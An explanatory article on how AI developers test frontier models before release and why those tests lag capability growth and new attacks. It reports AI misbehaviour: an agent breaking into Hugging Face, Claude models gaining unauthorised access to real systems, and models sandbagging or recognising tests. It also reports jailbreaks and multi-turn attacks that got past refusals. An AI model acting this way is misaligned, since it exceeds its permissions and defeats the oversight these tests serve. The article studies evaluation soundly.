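# Pre-deployment AI safety tests and the pace of new attacks

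## What developers test before they release a model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Before release, the developer's staff, and sometimes outside specialists, test the model for dangerous abilities, weak protections and unintended behaviour. This pre-deployment evaluation is used to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Much of this testing happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, and legislators have begun to write parts of the practice into law.

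### Capability, safeguards and alignment

Developers run three kinds of tests. To see how they differ, suppose a school buys a maths tutor built on an AI model.

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do. For the tutor, the teachers would switch off every restriction, give it last year's exam paper and count the right answers. Developers worry about abilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or mount advanced cyberattacks. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes procedures for finding out whether a model has such abilities. These tests depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. If the tutor had no room to write out its working, for example, a low score would be weak evidence that it couldn't answer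 the questions.

A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and monitoring hold against people trying to misuse the model. For example, a school might want its AI tutor to give hints and never full solutions, so its teachers pose as pupils for an afternoon and try everything they can think of to get a solution out of it. Deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail is called red-teaming.

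An alignment evaluation tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends when nobody is attacking it. For example, if the teachers give the tutor forty papers to mark, testers check whether it marked all forty or marked thirty and reported forty. Testers need a standard of intended behaviour to compare against, and OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

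Capability tests and alignment tests are easy to confuse because both record what the model did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, distinguishes ability from propensity on the grounds that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when the system will attempt it. For example, an AI tutor that can solve a whole exam may be less likely to report a false tally than a much weaker one.

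### Results before and after mitigation

Testers can examine a model before its developer adds safety measures (pre-mitigation) or afterwards (post-mitigation). *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should run both kinds of test and publish both sets of results, and reports that most published only one.

The pre-mitigation result shows what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed completely. An attacker could cause this with a jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's refusals), by training the model further, or by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The post-mitigation result shows how well the safeguards work.

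Bowen and colleagues compared four models, all long since replaced by newer ones, to show why one figure is not enough. They measured the models' chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger safety filters. They then turned those questions into requests a would-be weapon builder might make and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
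|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | below 15% |

o1 looks as worrying as GPT-4o on knowledge alone and no different from Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance alone, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would have yielded much more than one of Gemini. The researchers had no access to the unprotected models, so the knowledge column is a stand-in for a true pre-mitigation test. They present the exercise as a demonstration of method rather than a formal safety evaluation.

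Relying on post-mitigation results can also mislead. A model with no chemistry capability can't provide dangerous chemistry information, so a careless reader could count it as passing. That result is weak evidence about the safety of a successor that is more capable in chemistry.

### From threat model to release decision

Developers base their tests on a threat model, a description of who could cause harm, how, and what the AI model would contribute. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collected examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including OpenAI's definition of "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

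The definition shapes the test by specifying novices rather than professors, known threats, and a comparison with what people could do using 2021 tools. Testers design a capability evaluation to fit the threat model, run it, and compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too. The decision about whether to release the model comes after these steps.

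Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. At the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

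OpenAI's Astra model went through this process in the summer of 2026. The company first judged that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model meets the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, and the company then released it with stronger safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers. In both cases, the rating mainly affected who could use the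 model and with what safeguards, rather than whether it was released.

Developers can also add safeguards when a test gives no clear answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, records that several developers in 2025 could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution.

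The chain depends on the threat models. If a danger is missing from them, nobody designs a test for it, so there is no result to compare with a threshold, and the release goes ahead much as it would if someone had looked for the danger and found nothing. In the school example, the teachers thought of pupils trying to get solutions out of the tutor, but not of a pupil asking it for a classmate's marks. The tutor may pass all their tests and still hand over the marks on its first morning.

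Safeguard tests are also limited by what testers know, because they can try only the attacks they know of or can invent. A new attack category, a family of attacks that work on the same principle, may defeat protections that passed every earlier test. Red-teaming helps because red teams can adapt to the model and explore without a script. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, and that the team's make-up, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use can all change the outcome.

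A safety test can miss even a known danger if its format is wrong for detecting it. Business Standard reports that, in a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that tests built on single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. To address part of this problem, OpenAI signed agreements in November with four independent evaluators, one of which, Transluce, will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

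Waiting until release to test a model also makes less sense now, because a model can do harm before then. The AI agent that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026 did so while OpenAI was still testing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and places alignment testing at the internal deployment stage. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further and require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training a new frontier model or using it in-house.

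### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model crosses one. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

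The twelve documents differ a good deal. All describe safeguards for deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to full elicitation in seven. They also differ in the dangers they cover, which matters because developers test for the dangers they list. Eleven name biological or chemical weapons in some form. Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's are among the few that name manipulation. Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery are well-known harms, but Bengio and colleagues observe that they receive less emphasis.

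OpenAI lists different risks in different documents, depending on each document's purpose. Its *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI set out to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

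Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some places now require them by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This makes developers describe a danger somewhat before it arises, but it does not help with dangers that nobody has thought to measure.

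### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". A model may therefore be less useful or more dangerous than its test scores suggest.

They trace it to three limitations. First, many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. With multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, benchmark performance can differ from performance in actual use. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, testing before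 release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail, because people use general-purpose models for so many purposes. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their results harder to trust.

There is little dispute that the gap exists. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus on the need to close it promptly.

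### A claim about three rates

Under that definition, the evaluation gap need not widen over time, because tests could miss the same share of dangers every year. A stronger claim is that tests lag because model capabilities grow, new attack categories are discovered, and tests and frameworks are revised at different rates. If capabilities and attacks advance faster than the revisions, even a diligent developer will be testing for the dangers of an earlier model.

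People who work on the problem disagree about how far tests lag behind new attacks. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers' self-evaluation is structurally incapable of ensuring safety, partly because testing is episodic while attackers' tactics keep evolving. It cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. This shows that attacks continue after release, but not that the methods were new or that a better test would have missed them. The UK's AI Security Institute makes the more measured claim, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that recent progress in capabilities has "outpaced several practices" for managing risk. Defenders also revise their methods, with some success. Bengio and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks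 on safeguards has been falling, though it remains relatively high.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because the rates are in different units, so nobody can subtract one from another to calculate the lag. Researchers often express capability growth as a doubling time, for example of the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Attack discovery is measured in new categories per year, and the count depends on what qualifies as new. Revision is measured in months between two versions of a document.

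Dates are easier to compare for each danger: when a model first had the ability or an attack first appeared, when someone first tested for it, and when a framework first mentioned it. By that measure, a framework that changes slowly may do no harm if it already covers what comes next. OpenAI's framework included the Critical threshold before the company judged that any of its models had reached it, so a rule already existed when Astra did.

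## What a passed test can rule out

It helps to know how much a passed test proves on the day testers run it before asking how quickly tests fall behind. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) argues that safety evaluations are experiments, so readers should ask, as they would of any experiment, what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. Two simple statistical tools help answer this. The rule of three bounds how often a failure could still occur after a run of tests without one. The Good–Turing estimate gives the share of future failures that will be of a kind nobody has recorded.

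### The rule of three

Suppose testers send the school's maths tutor 3,000 requests for a full solution, drawn at random from the ones pupils make, and the tutor gives only hints every time. Its true failure rate may be zero, or just low enough that no failure appeared in 3,000 tries. If the tutor fails on each request independently with probability p, the probability of n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

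The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A tutor with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in 95% or more of such test runs.

With 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If a product gets 10 million such requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, but 3,000 runs are too few to show that. Testers would need three million clean runs to lower the bound to ten failures a day.

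The trials also have to be independent. If the testers had asked 30 questions 100 times each, they would know a lot about how consistently the tutor handles those 30 questions. But as evidence about other questions pupils might ask, the test would be closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, so the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 3/30, or 10%.

Even with perfect independence, the bound holds only for the situations the testers sampled. If they sampled requests that pupils make in term time, the bound doesn't cover the week before an exam, when pupils are more desperate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test.

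### The Good–Turing estimate

The second tool uses a record of past failures to estimate the probability that the next one will be of a new kind. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of failures that are the only one of their kind, divided by the total number of failures. Suppose the school has logged 200 failures by its tutor and sorted them into kinds, such as giving away a solution or miscounting papers. If 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimated probability is 12/200, or 6%.

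This works because we can treat a failure picked at random from the log as if it had just happened. It would look new if the log contained no other failure like it, which is the case for 12 in 200 failures.

The estimate is useful because it lets the school infer something about unseen failures from the ones it has seen. But 6% is a share of failures, so it could be one new kind that happens often or fifty that happen once each, and the method doesn't measure how bad they would be. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the failures. If the school merges similar kinds, fewer will have appeared only once, and the estimate will fall even though the tutor hasn't changed.

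### Attackers and stronger models

Both tools assume that future inputs will be drawn at random from the same pool as the test inputs. That may be close enough to true for ordinary pupils with ordinary questions, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

If one phrasing in a billion makes the tutor hand over full solutions, three thousand random requests will almost certainly miss it, and the rule of three will give a correct, very low bound on the failure rate for random requests. Suppose one pupil then finds the phrasing and posts it in the class chat. The failure rate among pupils who use it is now 100%, and the bound doesn't apply to them because their requests are no longer random.

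The Good–Turing estimate fails because attackers respond to defences. Once the school has fixed the most common kinds of failure in its log, pupils who still want solutions have to look for other ways to get them. The share of failures that are new will then climb above 6%, because the log records what worked before the fixes.

A stronger model can fail in new ways even without an attacker. If the next version of the tutor can send email, it can send a pupil's marks to the wrong parent. That failure could not have appeared among the 200 or in the 3,000 clean runs of the old version, because the old version could not send email.

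### Whether a fixed defence can anticipate every prompt

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails, meaning the rules and filters around a model, can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. The paper derives the result from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

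The proof uses a later version of Gödel's theorem, about the length of computer programs. It considers the statement "no program of length n or less prints x", where x is a prompt that a policy forbids. There are only finitely many programs that short but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement must be true for some of them. Suppose a checker, an automatic procedure for verifying proofs, could confirm the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints that prompt. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the program would be shorter than n and would print x, which contradicts the statement. So some of these statements are true, but the checker can never confirm them.

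Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this step is weaker than the rest of the argument. The checker can't prove a fact about the length of programs that print a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without that fact. For example, a filter that blocked everything would let no attack through, though it would make the model useless. The theorem is therefore better read as an analogy for the difficulty of defence than as a proof that every defence will let some attack through.

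Vassilev's practical argument doesn't depend on the theorem. Real models accept only prompts up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle. But nobody could compile it, because Vassilev notes that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every string that fits. A thousand common words can be combined into 10⁶⁰ different twenty-word prompts, and a machine that tested a billion of them a second would need more than 10⁴³ years to finish. Most of those prompts are nonsense, but people can express one harmful request in a vast number of sensible ways.

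NIST recommends constantly red-teaming, continually updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's goal is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. On this view, a safeguard evaluation can show roughly what resources an attack takes, but it can't show that no attack exists.

Some products' safeguards recently took little effort to bypass. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a covert test that the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published on 18 November 2026. Investigators gave each of four popular chatbots one of two attack scenarios. All four refused at first, but in under twelve hours each had produced a plan that the office considered viable. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded four passes. The investigators used consumer versions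 from that spring, and one scenario per chatbot is not enough to estimate a failure rate. A viable plan also doesn't establish uplift, which depends on what the same people could have done without the chatbot.

### Why a capability result is a lower bound

In a capability evaluation, the worrying result is that the model succeeds. Completing a dangerous task shows that the model can do it, but failing shows only that it did not do it with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and how close that bound is to the model's actual ability depends on how well testers elicit it.

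The number of attempts alone can determine whether a model appears able to do a task. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task once in 20 tries. A tester who gives it one try has a 95% chance of recording a failure, while someone who gives it 100 independent tries has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If success is easy to recognise, that person loses little but time on the failed tries.

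The help that a model gives also depends on how people ask and whether they have altered the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute compared models with ordinary web search on three kinds of fraud and cybercrime. The models of the time gave minimal practical help. But the institute got substantially more help from openly downloadable models after further training had removed their safeguards, and indirect questions also elicited more. Reporting only the first result would have been accurate but would have understated the help a determined criminal could get.

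Faulty tools can also hide a model's ability. In November 2026 the commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which expert teams worked with its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the product and its tools rather than to the model. Better tools might have raised the scores, but we can't tell from the account by how much.

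A developer can allow for this by setting its capability threshold below the level it fears, which leaves a margin for ability that the tests didn't bring out. The margin is useful only if the threshold is clear. The same commentator agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the next biology threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed it.

All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well on the test. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because it was instructed to or by its own choice. Its score would still be a valid lower bound, but its actual capabilities could be much greater. How much to trust a clean result then depends on assessment reliability,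 the probability that the test would have detected a problem if there were one.

### What 210 safety benchmarks look for

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks to find out which dangers they test for. It sorts them with a matrix that former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made famous, which separates awareness (whether people have a risk in mind) from understanding (whether they have evidence about how it occurs).

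| Type of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Established risks that people actively monitor | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that people expect but do not yet understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere that safety testers overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

So 81% of the benchmarks test for familiar risks, usually with ready-made prompts. The third row, with five benchmarks, is perhaps the most embarrassing, because researchers already know about those risks. They have long known, for example, that models get worse on data unlike their training data, but few safety benchmarks check for it. The two benchmarks in the last row replaced ready-made prompts with open-ended methods, such as putting several models together to see what happened.

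The rule of three works within the first row, where testers know what counts as a failure and can count the trials without one. The Good–Turing estimate can also indicate that the other rows aren't empty, but neither method can identify what belongs in them.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate, which treats all failures alike. If the tutor fails 10,000 times a day, it matters whether it gives away algebra solutions or encourages pupils to hurt themselves. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the scale they use.

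A failure rate also means little unless we know how often the situation arises. Suppose two schools use the same tutor, which gives in to 1% of requests for full solutions. If such requests make up 10% of messages at one school and 1% at the other, the first school will see ten times as many failures per message, although the tutor's benchmark score is the same. When Yu and colleagues adjusted benchmark results for how common each problem is in real use, they found that systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk.

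One recommendation is to treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk after release, since real use brings situations that the benchmark left out. This is sound for the failure rate per harmful request, but a benchmark can overstate the failure rate per use, because many benchmarks consist mostly of harmful requests, while most ordinary requests are harmless.

The review covers only published benchmarks, and the tests that developers run privately before a release may be broader. Sorting the benchmarks into rows also took judgment, but a few disputed placements would not close a gap of 170 to 2. Only 72 of the benchmarks state which risks they cover, so a reader of the other 138 has to work out which risks a good score does not rule out.

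### Single prompts and refusal rates

Some developers now make similar criticisms of their own tests. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic concedes that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means, in practice, that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The company had already called many evaluation suites limited indicators of capability or safety in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023).

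The November paper deals with tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm. One measure it criticizes is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. As Business Standard reports, a model that refused every question about suicide would get an excellent score on such a test. It would also turn away people in crisis who needed sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore wants testers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A developer that measures only one of the two can improve its score by making the model worse on the other.

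The paper's other main criticism is of tests that use a single prompt. A model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth, so Anthropic grades whole conversations and fails the model if any reply in one is inappropriate. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with 20 replies would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one bad reply. Real replies aren't independent, and a persistent user may push the figure higher.

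Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* reports that researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, tested AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks. They gave several leading models 176 harmful tasks. Some models completed about twice the share of harmful tasks over a series of messages as in existing single-message tests. The researchers had also expected agents to be easier to misuse in languages with less training data, but completion rates were very similar across all seven languages they tried. Concentrating tests on rare languages would therefore have been a mistake.

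A high score on a safety test can apply to only a narrow range of situations. In an account of how it protects users' well-being, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, since succeeded by newer models, responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests involving clear risk. That figure does not cover longer conversations, which Anthropic tested separately because a model's behaviour can change as a user shares more context.

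A model can also pass a test without being safe in other ways. If test questions have leaked into the training data, it may pass by recognising them rather than by handling them well. Many developers use another AI model as the judge, which may mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful information follows. Small design choices also matter. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan notes that results can change with the order of the answer options.

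To get closer to real use, Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, so the conversation can develop differently each time. This covers a wider range of conversations than a fixed script, but it is still a sample, and it depends on how well a model imitates people. In separate guidance on evaluations, Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and advises developers to check them against real usage where they can.

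### How other engineers manage without testing everything

No engineering field tests everything, so it may seem unfair to hold any of this against AI developers. In aviation, for example, regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flight tests alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

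Aircraft engineers get around this by relying on other evidence. They work out the failure rate of the whole from the failure rates of its parts, and they duplicate the parts that matter most. They also set limits on speed, altitude and load, and test well outside them. For example, a wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. Because stress rises with load in a way they understand, a wing that holds at 150% will hold at 100%, and they don't need to test every load in between. When an aircraft crashes, independent investigators find out why, and the lessons apply to the whole fleet.

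Software engineers have a different advantage because they can read the code. If a program treats every age over 18 the same way, they can test 19 and skip 20 to 100. For the most critical flight software, they must also show that their tests exercised every decision in the code. These methods still miss security flaws, which people regularly find later, but testers can at least say which parts of the program they have covered.

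AI developers have only part of this. A language model has no components with known failure rates, and nobody can read its weights as an engineer reads code. Passing a hard test also doesn't guarantee passing an easier one. A model might resist an expert red team for a week and then fail when a teenager phrases a request oddly, whereas a wing doesn't break under half the load it has already carried. Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea of a safety margin, but nobody yet has an equivalent of the load curve to calculate one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the measurement science of AI safety as relatively immature.

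Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the use of established safety engineering on frontier AI "remains comparatively limited", but they point to proposals that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation.

Monitoring after release is further along. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for possible misuse right after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1%. Since June 2026 it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. These results are good evidence for monitoring after release, but they don't show how much misuse remains hidden, because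 the comparison can't count conversations that both systems miss.

Developers have begun to investigate accidents as well. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Unlike an air accident investigation, this review began because the company chose to do it. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and encourages other developers to do the same kind of review.

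Engineers in safety-critical fields also write down why their tests support their conclusion, so that others can challenge the argument. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that AI developers should do the same with the assumptions behind their evaluations, including assumptions about what the tests leave out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly does this. It presents the company's case on misaligned models as numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient", and lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. An aircraft maker can support the equivalent claim with decades of accident records from similar machines, but Anthropic's models have few predecessors and a short history of use.

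## Capability growth and the time it takes to build a test

Testers design a test for current models and then use it on later ones. The longer the test takes to build and the faster models improve, the more outdated it is by the time testers use it. The best-known measure of this improvement is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

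METR begins by paying people to do tasks and timing them. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has a result that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task without prior context. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knows the project might need less time.

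emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a summary of METR's 2025 paper, explains that people earned extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR sets the length of a task at the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

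METR then gives a model the same tasks, with six tries at each, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time people need for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task, so the model's 80% time horizon is one hour. METR publishes both the 50% and the 80% figures.

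The result measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, for example, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

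### Why there are several doubling times

In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the 50% horizon, each with a different starting year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and gives a doubling time of about four months for the earlier chart. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the latest doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and says GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Both claims come from a report in The Information, so they deserve less confidence than METR's January figures.

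| Data | Doubling time | Growth in the horizon over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Models since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |
| Later reading of the earlier chart | about 4 months | 8 times |
| November 2026 update, as reported | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Much of the spread comes from the starting year. The series from 2019 includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which date from a period when the horizon grew more slowly. The series from 2024 leaves that period out, but it has fewer models, so one unusual result can change the trend a lot.

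The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. In March it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January figures aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

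Some of the recent rapid growth may be noise. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that estimated tenfold growth per year, pointed out that the 50% and 80% horizons had moved together in the past but had then diverged. One explanation they considered was that measurement error had inflated the newest 50% figures. Four months is a reasonable working figure for the doubling time, but a careful planner would also run the calculation with three and six months.

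### Growth during a delay

If the horizon doubles every T days, then over a delay of d days it grows by a factor of

2^(d/T)

Suppose a test suite takes six months to build. If the horizon doubles every 196.5 days, the models it tests will have a horizon 1.9 times as long as models had when the work began. The factor is 2.8 for a doubling time of 122 days, or about four months, and 4.2 for 88.6 days. A team that designed its suite around a model with a ten-hour horizon would be testing models with horizons of 19, 28 or 42 hours.

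Six months is not an extreme assumption. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) listed extending the time-horizon method among the organisation's major projects, and the suite with much longer tasks came out a year later. METR also did plenty of other work that year, including releasing the January version, so the new tasks didn't take twelve months of full-time work. But the relevant delay is calendar time, and at a four-month doubling time the horizon grows eightfold in a year.

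Test builders can design a suite for future models, but the longer tasks it needs are expensive to time. Suppose a team spends six months building a suite and wants it to stay useful for a year after that. Over those 18 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 22 times. If the best model starts with a 12-hour horizon, the suite will need tasks of around 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. Someone then has to measure how long people take to complete them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled work in a study of AI research costs. At that rate, one person's attempt at one such task would cost about $40,000, and METR prefers to average several attempts.

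### What a longer horizon does not measure

A model's danger doesn't grow in proportion to its horizon. Suppose a model's horizon grows from 5 hours to 21, or 4.2 times as long, with b still set at 1. On the curve, its chance of completing a one-hour task rises only from 83% to 95%, because it could already do the task most of the time. Its chance of completing a 40-hour task rises from 11% to 34%. The change in danger therefore depends on how long the harmful task is. It also depends on factors the horizon doesn't measure, such as whether an attacker can get materials or whether the safeguards hold.

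The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects, among other things, that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts much of the first criticism. For example, its original suite has no tasks that involve working with or against other agents, and few in which a mistake has serious consequences.

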